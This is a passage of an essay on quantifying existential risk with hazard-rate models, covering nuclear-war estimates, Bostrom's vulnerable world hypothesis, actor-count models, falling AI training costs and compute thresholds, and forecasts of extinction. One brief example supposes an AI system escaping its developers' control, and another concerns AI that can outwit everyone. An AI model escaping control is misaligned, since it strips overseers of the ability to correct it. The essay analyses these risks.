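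Bundy may have been too optimistic. Hellman points out that nobody in Washington knew at the time that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet forces on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons. A member of one submarine's crew later said that the captain, under attack from American destroyers, ordered the nuclear torpedo armed before another officer dissuaded him. Hellman thinks 25% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the crew would have used it. But Baum and colleagues cite other accounts in which the submarine never came close to launching it. They compiled 60 incidents that might have threatened to become nuclear war, and found that experts disagreed about whether many of them came close or none did, so they declined to give a probability.

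Vinton Cerf, one of the inventors of the internet and Hellman's partner in the 2021 exchange, thinks that numbers are unnecessary. He argues that if a man wearing an explosive vest sat down beside you and explained that the buttons were in Washington and Moscow, you would leave without asking about the annual probability of an explosion. This shows that the risk is worth reducing, but not whether it justifies a world government. For a remedy that drastic, the difference between 1% and 0.01% a year matters a great deal.

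### Recent estimates

The most careful recent figures come from Open Nuclear Network (2024), which asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median participant spent nine hours on the survey and a follow-up about policy. The experts' median answer was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%, or about 0.25% and 0.05% a year if the risk is spread evenly. Both are lower than Hellman's 1%, although he had in mind a full-scale war, and a smaller one could also kill 10 million people.

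These were still the main figures in the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, a seminar on a later article about the survey. Of the policies participants considered, the most promising was a system for several countries to communicate in a crisis. They rated a promise never to use nuclear weapons first as less important. Carnegie Endowment (2025) held three workshops with experts and forecasters to study how far the two groups disagree about nuclear use and escalation, and why.

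The highest and roughest of the recent estimates comes from the Nobel physicist David Gross, who in 2026 put the risk of nuclear war at 2% a year and described the number as crude, according to Particle.news' *Nobel Physicist David Gross Puts Nuclear-War Risk at 2% a Year*. Gross translated it into an expected time of about 35 years, but that is the half-life. The mean wait at 2% a year is 50 years.

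Gross gave several reasons for thinking the danger is greater than people assume, including the decline of arms control, the war in Europe and recent strikes on Iran. The Global Challenges Foundation's *GCF Risk report 2026* (2025) describes a similar trend without giving a probability. It reports that states are increasingly willing to sidestep the norms of restraint, and that some have reconsidered acquiring nuclear weapons since the invasion of Ukraine. If this is right, averages since 1945 may underestimate the present rate.

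People now use the compounding argument for more modest purposes than Russell did. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* calculates that a 0.04% annual risk of nuclear weapons being used comes to about 1 in 33 by 2100, while a 1% annual risk makes their use more likely than not. It concludes that small policy changes, in either direction, have large effects when they last for decades.

### What 81 years without nuclear war can rule out

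There has been no nuclear attack in the 81 years since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The table gives the chance of 81 years without an attack at different constant hazard rates.

| Yearly hazard rate | Whose estimate | Chance of 81 years without war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Superforecasters, Open Nuclear Network | 96% |
| 0.25% | Experts, Open Nuclear Network | 82% |
| 0.5% | Top of Hellman's 2008 range | 67% |
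| 1% | Hellman and Cerf, Hellman's central figure | 44% |
| 2% | Gross, in Particle.news | 19% |
| 3% | Hellman and Cerf, top of Hellman's likely range | 8% |
| 10% | Hellman and Cerf, Hellman's upper limit | 0.02% |

If the chance of nuclear war were above about 3.6% a year, a run this long without one would happen less than one time in twenty. By that common standard, the record rules out such rates, and Snow's certainty with them, but not 1% or even 3%. Excluding 1% a year by the same standard would take 298 years without a nuclear war, and excluding 0.1% would take nearly 3,000.

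The record is weak evidence for the lower rates as well. A run of 81 years without nuclear war is only about twice as likely at 0.02% a year as at 1%, so someone who thought the two rates equally plausible in 1945 should now lean only slightly towards the lower one. Hellman starts counting in 1955 because he thinks there was no real nuclear deterrence between two sides before then. This shortens the run to 71 years and raises its chance at 1% a year to 49%. The fact that only survivors can look back matters less here than with natural extinction, because most nuclear wars would leave people alive to record them.

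All these figures assume a constant rate, which is the assumption Nye rejects. If the rate varied, the record limits the total hazard since 1945 but doesn't show how it was spread over the years. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably carried more than a tenth of all the risk between 1955 and 2021. Suppose that 1962 had a one-in-three chance of nuclear war and every other year had 0.5%. The chance of getting through all 81 years is then 45%, almost the same as at a constant 1%, so the absence of war can't show which history is true. The chance of another 81 years without nuclear war, however, is 44% at a constant 1% but 67% at 0.5%, provided there is never another year like 1962.

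## Why would the danger keep returning as technology advances?

The nuclear debate concerned a single technology, which nine governments now possess. As technology advances, people may invent new dangerous technologies, more people may gain access to the old ones, and the cost of using them may fall. Danger could therefore keep returning even if the danger from any one technology fades as people learn to manage it, as a critic of the hazard-rate argument can reasonably hope.

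### State risk and transition risk

**State risk** comes from living with a technology that already exists, and it grows the longer that state lasts. The false alarms that worried Russell are an example, since every year with bombers on alert brought new chances of a mistake. **Transition risk** comes from developing or deploying a new technology. For example, an AI system might escape its developers' control the first time they run it.

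A state risk accumulates for as long as the dangerous state lasts. At 1% a year, it reaches about 10% after ten years and 18% after 20, so it helps to leave the state sooner. A transition risk of 10% is still 10% if the step takes 20 years, and hurrying may raise it. Humanity goes through each transition only once, so a single transition can't make eventual ruin certain unless it is certain to fail. The long-run argument therefore holds only if a dangerous state lasts or transitions keep coming.

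### New inventions

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, and Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy.

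Humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to build. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that, as far as anyone knows, no private group has ever had a bomb. Bostrom imagines a world in which physics had turned out differently and any science student could build one from common materials. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he could not have known which of these worlds he lived in.

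Suppose every draw has the same chance q of being black. The chance that n draws include at least one black ball is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

This is the constant-hazard formula for catastrophe, with inventions in place of years. The yearly hazard also depends on the pace of research. If q is 1 in 1,000 and people make ten draws a year, the yearly hazard is about 1%. Slower research lowers it, but the same number of draws carries the same total risk however long they take, unless people use the extra time to prepare.

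The total risk is limited if the urn is finite. With 500 balls left and q still at 1 in 1,000, the chance of ever drawing a black one is 39%. Even an endless urn leaves some chance of survival if the risk per draw falls fast enough. If it starts at 1 in 1,000 and falls by 1% with each draw, the risks add up to 0.1, and the chance of ever drawing a black ball is 9.5%. If it falls in proportion to one over the number of draws, a black ball is certain to be drawn eventually, as in the earlier series of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

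Even if the urn is finite, the danger can persist until the last ball is drawn. The 39% is the chance that at least one of the 500 balls is black, and if one is, people who keep drawing until the urn is empty will certainly find it. If exactly one ball is black, the hazard rises with each draw that misses it, from 1 in 500 on the first draw to 1 in 499 on the second and eventually to certainty on the last.

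Bostrom hypothesizes that the urn of possible inventions contains at least one black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If so, humanity can't become safe just by inventing everything it can. It has to stop drawing before it reaches the black ball or be ready when it does. Bostrom thinks being ready would require far stronger policing and global governance. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

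Nobody can measure q, partly because nobody can say what counts as one draw. Bostrom includes scientific ideas and institutional designs as well as machines. If humanity has made 1,000 draws in the past 200 years without a black ball, the one-in-twenty standard that ruled out high rates of nuclear war also rules out a q above about 0.3%. If it has made a million draws, the limit on q is a thousand times lower, but there are a thousand times as many draws each year, so the upper limit on the yearly hazard is still about 1.5%. That limit applies to the future only if new inventions resemble old ones and arrive at the same pace, which is doubtful when the worry is that inventions are becoming more powerful.

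The hypothesis also covers disasters well short of extinction. Bostrom includes any that kills at least 15% of the world's population or reduces world output by more than half for over a decade. An invention must therefore be less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than to cause a disaster of this size.

Black balls pose a repeated transition risk, because the danger arrives with each invention. Grey balls such as nuclear weapons create a state risk. That risk can end, since Bostrom describes vulnerabilities that open with an invention and close once protection becomes affordable. But the total hazard can persist even if every vulnerability eventually closes. Suppose a new one opens every 20 years, stays open for 40 and carries a risk of 0.05% a year during that time. Two are then open at any time, so the total hazard stays at 0.1% a year for as long as such inventions continue.

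### More actors

A technology can become more dangerous long after its invention, as more people gain the means to misuse it. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, describes this with two numbers. E is the number of actors (people, groups or states) who could end civilization. P is the chance per year that any one of them does so, on purpose or by accident. If the actors behave independently and both numbers stay constant, the chance of surviving y years is

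(1 − P)^(E × y).

The yearly hazard is about E × P, so the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P). This is the earlier half-life formula with the hazard split into two factors.

With 180,000 actors and a P of one in ten million, the hazard is 1.8% a year and the median survival time is about 39 years. One actor alone would take ten million years on average to cause a catastrophe, so the danger comes from the number of actors. To raise the median to 1,000 years with the same number of actors, P would have to fall to about one in 260 million.

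Sotos, a physician, based the figure of 180,000 on a search of PubMed, a database of biomedical articles. The search found 585,004 articles on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015, with about 1.56 million different author names. Nearly 180,000 of those names appeared on five or more articles. Sotos uses this as a rough count of the people who could exploit a civilization-ending technique if somebody discovered one.

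The 39 years is not a forecast for today's world. Sotos puts the current E at about two, for the leaders of the United States and Russia, and acknowledges that far fewer than 180,000 people actually engineer organisms. In a near-term example, Sotos supposes that a few innovations raise E to 10,000. At the same P, the chance of catastrophe reaches 1% after ten years, and the median survival time is about 700 years.

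Even for a future in which the technique exists, 180,000 looks too high for E. Sotos defines E as the number of actors who could carry out every step needed to end civilization, and writing five articles in a field doesn't show that someone could do that. No data support the value of P. Since only the product of E and P matters, an error in either by the same factor changes the answer equally.

The most doubtful assumption is that every attempt succeeds. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the median would rise from 39 years to about 3,900. Sotos also leaves out the effects of near misses. At that success rate, the world would see a failed attempt about every 56 years, and on average 99 failures before the first success. Governments would very likely learn from them. They might restrict access, which lowers E, or build defences, which lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds.

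Sotos replies that a defence against one kind of attack may not work against the next, and that governments have to invent a defence, distribute it and decide to use it in time. The danger could then persist as a series of short vulnerable periods. These are fair reasons to doubt that defences will always work, but they don't justify assuming that they always fail.

Other changes to the model make the outlook worse. A few reckless actors can add more risk than everyone else put together. One extra actor with a 10% chance per year of causing a catastrophe would add more than five times the hazard of the 180,000 others combined. Sotos describes the extreme case, in which someone learns the technique specifically to end civilization and catastrophe follows immediately.

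E may also grow. If it grows by 2% a year, the 39-year median falls to about 29 years. Longer medians shrink by more, because growth has more time to compound. Even 1% annual growth cuts a 600-year median to about 195 years. If E grew by 2% a year indefinitely, P would have to fall by more than about 2% a year to leave any chance of surviving forever. Unlimited growth is unrealistic, but if E levels off and P doesn't change, the hazard becomes constant and ruin is still certain eventually. Either way, the spread of a technology produces a state risk that rises as access widens.

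Sotos built on a 2013 model by J. Cooper that had a much less gloomy result. Cooper assumed that each of ten billion people has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing a biological agent that kills half the population on average. If the population grows by 2% a year, the mean time until fewer than 4,000 people remain is 8,000 years. If any release ended civilization, as Sotos assumes, the median time until civilization ended would be about six hours with the same ten billion people.

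Most of this gap arises because Cooper's 8,000 years measures the time to near-extinction, whereas Sotos measures the time until a civilization can no longer send signals to other stars. Cooper's figures imply that releases start at a rate of about a thousand a year. Each one halves the population on average, and with it the number of potential attackers, so only about ten would happen in the first year, but those would kill more than 99% of people. Humanity presumably survives for millennia after that because, with a few hundred thousand people left, releases would come decades apart and the population could partly recover in between.

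### Falling costs

The number of actors who can build a dangerous technology depends partly on how much it costs. Few states have acquired nuclear weapons because the materials are hard to make. For advanced AI, an important scarce input is compute, the arithmetic operations used to train a model, and many proposals for controlling AI would monitor or limit it. But the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling as researchers find better methods.

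In an early study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that matching the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, took 44 times less compute by 2019, or about 1.7 times less each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a later estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of about three each year, and adds that the computing power a dollar buys grows by about 1.3 times a year. It concludes that inspectors would have to monitor more and more computers to detect training of the same capability.

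The estimate of sixfold a year comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combined scores from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of capability. The best models had improved partly because developers used more compute. To separate this from the effect of better algorithms, the researchers used three families of LLaMA models, each trained at several sizes with the same methods, to estimate how much capability rises with compute alone. They credited the rest of the improvement to better algorithms.

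If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, after five years it would be about 1/7,800 of the original amount. If computing power also kept getting 1.3 times cheaper each year, matching a training run that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $35,000.

This is only a central estimate. The three families gave yearly gains of 5, 4 and 20 times, and the full range runs from 1 (no gain) to 50. Ho and colleagues also assume that the gain is the same for small training runs as for large ones, which affects how soon actors with little compute can catch up. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help little or even do harm in small runs and are useful only in large ones.

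*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested small runs directly by training models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10^19 operations. At 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is about 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year. The study covered only the first stage of training and tested the models on fairly easy questions, so it may have missed some of the progress. Still, its result is a good reason not to apply the sixfold rate to a laboratory with a few dozen chips.

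| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the figure comes from | Compute needed after five years | Time for the compute needed to fall 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1/15 | 12.8 years |
| 1.9 times | Patel and Han, small training runs | 1/24 | 10.9 years |
| 3 times | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 1/243 | 6.3 years |
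| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 1/7,800 | 3.9 years |
| 20 times | Ho and colleagues, highest of three families | 1/3,200,000 | 2.3 years |

At any of these rates, a fixed limit on compute gradually stops working, because models below the limit become as capable as the ones it was meant to prevent. This takes a few years or more than a decade, depending on the rate.

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). A legal threshold of 10^26 could therefore miss capable models, according to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 since June (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). With progress at sixfold a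 year, lowering a threshold tenfold makes up for only about 15 months of progress. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research, which would shorten that time.

In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the user backslashN called the figures really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that how bad the news is depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, and that a statement about "most" Claude models does not rule out the strongest ones having used more. Both points are right, but falling compute requirements would eventually bring the more dangerous capabilities below any fixed limit too.

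Regulators could limit something other than compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect the second stage, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index, according to Radar Digital. A limit on what finished models can do would not go out of date the way a compute limit does, but inspectors would still have to find the models to test them, which gets harder as training gets cheaper.

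Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without paying to train it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the leading closed models by the measure in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average lag of about four months. Even at a sixfold annual reduction, the compute needed to train a given capability falls by less than half in four months. Publication therefore spreads a capability much faster than falling compute requirements do, and no limit on training can recall copies already downloaded.

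Sotos's formula shows how quickly wider access could raise the hazard. Suppose five companies can build a dangerous AI system, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If the number of companies stays at five, the median survival time is 139 years. If it doubles every year, the median falls to 6.6 years, by which time nearly 500 companies could build the system. The numbers are invented, but they show that a low hazard today doesn't guarantee a long survival time if access is growing fast.

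Falling costs produce both transition risk and state risk. Each new developer that reaches a dangerous capability goes through the same transition as the first, perhaps with less money for safety. Everyone else faces a state risk, because a new developer might try in any year. A critic who says the danger of AI is over once the first transition has gone well must explain what happens when the hundredth developer attempts it.

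One possible answer is that by then the rest of the world will have much stronger AI systems to defend itself. This is plausible for a system that is dangerous because it can outwit everyone, since a capability that was overwhelming five years earlier may no longer be. It is less plausible for a system that can help somebody build a weapon, because the weapon works just as well however good other people's AI has become. Cyberattacks fall in between. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open-weight model matches the closed models of about half a year earlier, so defenders with access to the best closed models have roughly that long to fix flaws before attackers using open-weight models can find them.

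## How does the argument change when nobody knows the hazard rate?

The value of P in Sotos's formula is a guess, and so are most of the hazard rates people propose for AI. Averaging the plausible rates and treating the average as the true rate makes the outlook over long periods seem much worse than the full range of rates implies.

### Two possible rates

Someone might think the hazard is equally likely to be 1% a year or zero. The average is 0.5%, and at a fixed 0.5% a year humanity would have only a 0.7% chance of lasting 1,000 years. But this person should put the chance at 50%, because humanity survives if the hazard is zero and almost certainly doesn't if it is 1%. The chance of surviving forever is also 50%.

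The estimated hazard falls as safe years go by. The chance of getting through a century without a catastrophe is 37% if the hazard is 1% a year and 100% if it is zero. After 100 safe years, a person who started with 50% credence (degree of belief) in each rate should lower their credence in the 1% rate to 0.37/1.37, or 27%. That reduces the estimated hazard from 0.5% to about 0.27% a year. The estimate falls because the person has learned more about which rate is probably true, not because the world has become safer.

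In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) proved the same result for interest rates. Economists multiply a future sum by a discount factor to get its value today. That factor depends on interest rates, and nobody knows what they will be in several centuries. Weitzman showed that economists should average the possible discount factors rather than the possible rates. The effective rate at any time is an average of the possible rates, each weighted by its probability times its discount factor. A high rate's discount factor shrinks faster than a low one's, so its share of the total weight goes to zero and the effective rate falls towards the lowest possible rate.

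For survival, the probability of surviving to a given year replaces the discount factor, and each possible hazard rate is weighted by the credence it deserves after that many safe years. *Extinction risk and longtermism* applies this to the Stern Review's extinction rate of 0.1% a year, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng considers at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally plausible should put the chance of surviving 10,000 years at 18%. Calculating that chance from the average of the two rates would give 0.4%.

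### When every possible rate is above zero

Giving a 50% probability to a hazard rate of exactly zero is generous. Someone might instead think the rate could be any positive number. A gamma distribution is a convenient way to express this. It gives each rate λ a weight proportional to λ^(*a*−1) × e^(−*b*λ). The average rate is *a*/*b*, and the distribution is roughly what someone would believe after seeing *a* catastrophes in *b* years.

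The chance of surviving t years at rate λ is e^(−λt). Multiplying the weights by this just changes b to b + t, so after t safe years the estimated hazard is a/(b + t). Averaging over all the rates gives a survival probability of

(b/(b + t))^a.

The estimated hazard falls towards zero, but ruin is still certain, because the distribution gives no weight to a perfectly safe world. The estimate falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to meet the finite-total condition. The earlier series of yearly risks, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, arises in a similar way if people start out thinking that every yearly risk between 0 and 1 is equally likely and update their estimate each year they survive.

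Psychologists use the same formula, with a = 1, for the value of delayed rewards. An animal that stores food may lose it to thieves at an unknown rate. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains that averaging over the possible rates makes the food's expected value fall quickly at first and more slowly later.

The table compares three sets of beliefs that all start with an estimated hazard of 0.5% a year.

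| Belief about the yearly hazard | Survival over 100 years | Survival over 1,000 years | Survival over 10,000 years | Survival forever | Estimated hazard after 100 safe years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.5% | 60.6% | 0.7% | practically zero | 0% | 0.5% |
| Gamma, a = 1 and b = 200 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 2.0% | 0% | 0.33% |
| Half credence in 1%, half in zero | 68.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50% | 0.27% |

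Even if ruin is certain eventually, it may be very far off. With a = 0.1 and b = 20, the average rate is again 0.5% and ruin is still certain, but much more of the weight lies on rates close to zero, so humanity has a 34% chance of lasting a million years.

Assumptions that look neutral can also have strong implications. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) considers civilizations that face several independent threats, and for each threat it treats every chance of survival from 0 to 100% as equally likely. With one threat, the average chance of surviving is 50%. With five it is 3%, and with ten it is 0.1%. An analyst who counts AI as three threats instead of one will therefore get a much lower chance of survival without having learned anything about AI.

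### Dangerous actors and unknown danger

Sotos remarked that any spread around the average value of P, an actor's yearly chance of ending civilization, would make survival less likely. This is true if the actors differ from each other, but false if they are all alike and nobody knows how dangerous they are.

Suppose the 180,000 actors in Sotos's example have an average P of one in ten million. If half of them have a P of two in ten million and the rest are harmless, the total hazard is 1.8% a year, and civilization has a 17% chance of surviving a century. If instead either all the actors have a P of two in ten million or all are harmless, with equal probability, the average P is the same, but the chance of surviving a century is 51%.

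Differences between actors matter little unless some of them are very dangerous. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives the general formula, which multiplies every actor's chance of not causing a catastrophe. If ten actors each have a 1% chance of causing one in a given year, the chance of a safe year is 90.4%. With one actor at 10% and nine harmless ones, it is 90%. The gap is largest when one actor is certain to cause a catastrophe. A hundred actors at 1% each leave a 37% chance of a safe year, but one actor at 100% and 99 harmless ones leave no chance, though the average risk per actor is still 1%.

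### Odds of 10^−3000

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, used the uncertainty about the rate to argue against constant-rate models. He was criticizing *Should We Prioritize Long-Term Existential Risk?* (Dickens, 2020), which proposed institutions that would keep existential risk permanently low, on the grounds that treaties and most other safety measures wear off. Dickens gave the example of a 50% risk of extinction per century, at which humanity lasts two centuries on average, and noted that each halving of the risk doubles that average.

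Shulman replied that a 50% risk per century gives civilization about a 10^−3000 chance of lasting a million years, a typical span for a mammal species. At 25% per century, the chance is about 10^−1250. Shulman called these odds absurd and blamed them on modelling "as though you have infinite certainty in a constant hazard rate". Anyone who thinks there is even a 1% chance that humanity will reach lasting safety should put the chance of surviving a million years at about 1% or more.

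Dickens answered that the constant rate was only an example. If the risk were 10% this century and 90% over all later centuries, institutions that lowered the risk in every later century could still be a better investment than measures that help only now. But Dickens considered those numbers unlikely.

The same dispute came up again two years later, when *The discount rate is not zero*, a forum essay, argued that old threats persist and new ones keep arriving, so humanity can expect to last about another 8,200 years. Shulman (2022), in *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'*, objected that this estimate requires more than 99% confidence that civilization will never reach a stable, safe state. Shulman thinks civilization will more likely than not reach one. If such a state lasted a billion years, even a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching it would raise humanity's average survival time to at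 least a million years.

Shulman cited Weitzman's result, and a reply under the essay pointed out a puzzle about it. In 2004 the economist Christian Gollier showed that the effective interest rate rises towards the highest possible one if investors judge projects by their future value rather than their present value. According to the reply, most economists in the debate now accept something like Weitzman's conclusion. The puzzle doesn't affect the survival calculation, because the overall chance of surviving is the average of the chances under each possible hazard rate.

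Shulman is right that nobody should be certain of a constant rate, but this doesn't settle how likely a safe state is. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival. At 5%, the average survival time would be at least 50 million years if the safe state lasted a billion, but humanity would have a 95% chance of never reaching it. The average is therefore a poor guide to the likely outcome, and such a high chance of ruin is a good reason to look for better institutions.

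### Is survival evidence of safety?

The estimated hazard falls from 0.5% to 0.27% if we count 100 safe years as evidence of lower risk. A sceptic might object, as with the natural record, that only survivors can look back, so they would see 100 safe years whatever the hazard was.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 planets are safe and the other 500 have a hazard of 1% a year. After a century, people remain on all the safe planets and on about 183 of the dangerous ones, so 73% of the 683 planets with survivors are safe. Survival is therefore evidence of safety, even though every survivor has the same record. Survivors who ignored their survival and put their chance of being on a safe planet at 50% would underestimate that chance.

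Only survivors can look back, and this does distort other evidence. A planet whose inhabitants study craters can't have had an impact that wiped them out, so its record will tend to understate how often such impacts happen. Astronomers can partly correct for this by studying the Moon, where craters form whether or not anyone on Earth survives.

Another argument from observer selection makes the outlook worse. If long-lived civilizations were common, most people would live late in the history of one. We live in a young civilization, which suggests that long-lived ones are rare. In the *Universal Doomsday* model, if there is a single threat and long-lived civilizations are a billion times as populous as short-lived ones, this reasoning lowers the average chance of survival from 50% to about 5%. More threats lower it further. But the argument depends on treating each of us as a random draw from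 everyone who will ever live, which philosophers dispute. The effect disappears if we also count our own existence as evidence for theories on which more people exist.

For AI, the bigger problem is the short record. Someone who started at even odds between a hazard of 1% a year and zero should still have 49% credence in the 1% rate after five safe years. Settling the question would take centuries, as it would for nuclear war, and a new and more dangerous technology could arrive long before then.

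*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* contrasts AI with asteroids. Scientists can learn the rate of asteroid impacts without waiting for a catastrophe, and with enough data people will reach the same answer whatever they believed at first. The essay argues that this fails for AI, where Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that advanced AI would kill everyone, start from fundamentally different pictures of the problem. That goes a little too far, because failed safety tests and minor accidents are evidence about AI, just as burst tyres were evidence about Concorde. But people who disagree about how an AI catastrophe would happen will also disagree about which accidents are warnings.

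The record also depends on who was enforcing limits at the time. A century without a catastrophe under a strict treaty is much stronger evidence about the residual hazard, the rate with the treaty in force, than about the ambient hazard, the rate the world would face without it. People can therefore have little idea of what would happen if they abolished a successful institution.

### What experts and forecasters estimate

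Because there is so little direct evidence, researchers have asked people for their judgement. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from superforecasters and subject experts and had them try to persuade each other. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.9%, excluding genetically engineered pandemics, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction by 2100 from all causes, though people who attend such a conference are probably more worried than most.

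Estimates for AI vary even more. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a survey that asked AI experts for the chance of human extinction within five years. The answers ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. With a range this wide, the result depends heavily on the method of averaging. If nine experts gave the lowest answer and one gave the highest, the median would be 1 in 100 billion and the mean would be 1%.

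| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Probability | Constant yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, cited by Lohn | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.005% |
| A group chosen for being concerned, cited by Lohn | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 25% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, in titotal | Extinction within five years | 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10 | 1 in 500 billion to 2% |
| Superforecasters, in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* | Extinction by 2100, leaving out engineered pandemics | 0.9% | 0.012% |
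| Participants at the 2008 Oxford conference | Extinction by 2100, all causes | 19% | 0.23% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe this century, all causes | 16.6% | 0.18% |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. Ord's covers every existential catastrophe, not just extinction. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave even odds that civilization would collapse by 2100, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that even a long collapse may be recoverable. The dates matter too, since the tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT and the rapid progress that followed.

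Another way to estimate the risk is to break the problem into parts. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen (2026) classifies the ways humanity might survive AI and uses them to produce rough estimates of P(doom). For example, if there are four independent ways to survive and catastrophe happens only if all four fail, the chance of catastrophe is 6% when each way has a 50% chance of working and 41% when each has a 20% chance. This method makes disagreements easier to locate, but someone still has to estimate the probability that each way works.

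*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard and found no single best method. Someone who can't decide between two estimates can give each some credence. Half credence in each of Lohn's two figures for AI gives a 49% chance of avoiding extinction from AI for 1,000 years, if the rates stay constant. Using their average, 0.19% a year, would give only 15%. After 100 safe years, the estimated hazard would only have fallen to 0.16% a year, so a century of experience would do little to settle the disagreement.

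### The shape of the hazard

Most of these forecasts end in 2100, but the case for permanent institutions depends on what happens afterwards. A forecast of a 1% chance of catastrophe over the next 75 years fits three different futures equally well. If the danger disappears after those 75 years, the chance over 1,000 years is also 1%. If the hazard rate is constant, it is about 13%. If the rate starts at zero and rises in proportion to time, it is 83%.

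In a 2026 preprint, Sepulveda-Jimenez compared three more elaborate models of the chance that civilization suffers an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years. In one, a time of perils gives way to safety. In another, civilization moves at random between stages with different competing risks. In the third, the hazard depends on how technological capability and governance develop. Sepulveda-Jimenez gave the models starting assumptions about the rates, used the record of human survival to limit the estimate of natural risk, and then updated them using the tournament's forecasts for 2100.

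The median chance of collapse ranged from about 1% to 49% across models. This gap was wider than the uncertainty within any one model, and Sepulveda-Jimenez attributes it almost entirely to the choice of model structure. The tournament asked about extinction, and the forecasts contained almost no information about how the chance of extinction relates to the chance of collapse. Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that any single figure for risk over such a long period mainly reflects the modeller's assumptions.

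That conclusion seems right for forecasts that stop in 2100, but the range depends on facts about AI as well as on mathematical choices. The 1% figure is for a "post-alignment" case, which seems to mean a world where people have already made AI reliably do what they intend. Research can make progress on whether they can do that long before anyone has 1,000 years of data.

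## Why might only permanent enforcement be enough?

Whether the danger fades after 2100 depends partly on whether anything other than enforcement can reduce it. The strongest case for permanent enforcement is that nothing else can, and this argument has four premises.

1. People can't unlearn how to make a dangerous technology.
2. The ambient hazard (the rate without enforcement) never falls below some floor, because a few people want to cause destruction and many others compete in dangerous ways.
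3. Only enforcement can restrain everyone who is able to cause a catastrophe.
4. If enforcement lapses, the hazard returns to its old level or a higher one.

If all four are true, a temporary institution only postpones the danger. Suppose the ambient hazard is 1% a year, and an institution holds it at 0.01% for a century and then closes. Humanity has a 99% chance of surviving that century but only a 37% chance of surviving the next. Ruin is still certain eventually, and on average it comes roughly a century later than without the institution.

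### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom argues for much of this in detail. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that some possible invention would almost certainly devastate civilization unless the world had first left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't watch people closely enough to stop nearly every serious crime before it happens, and no world body can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely. Many want money, power or status, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too.

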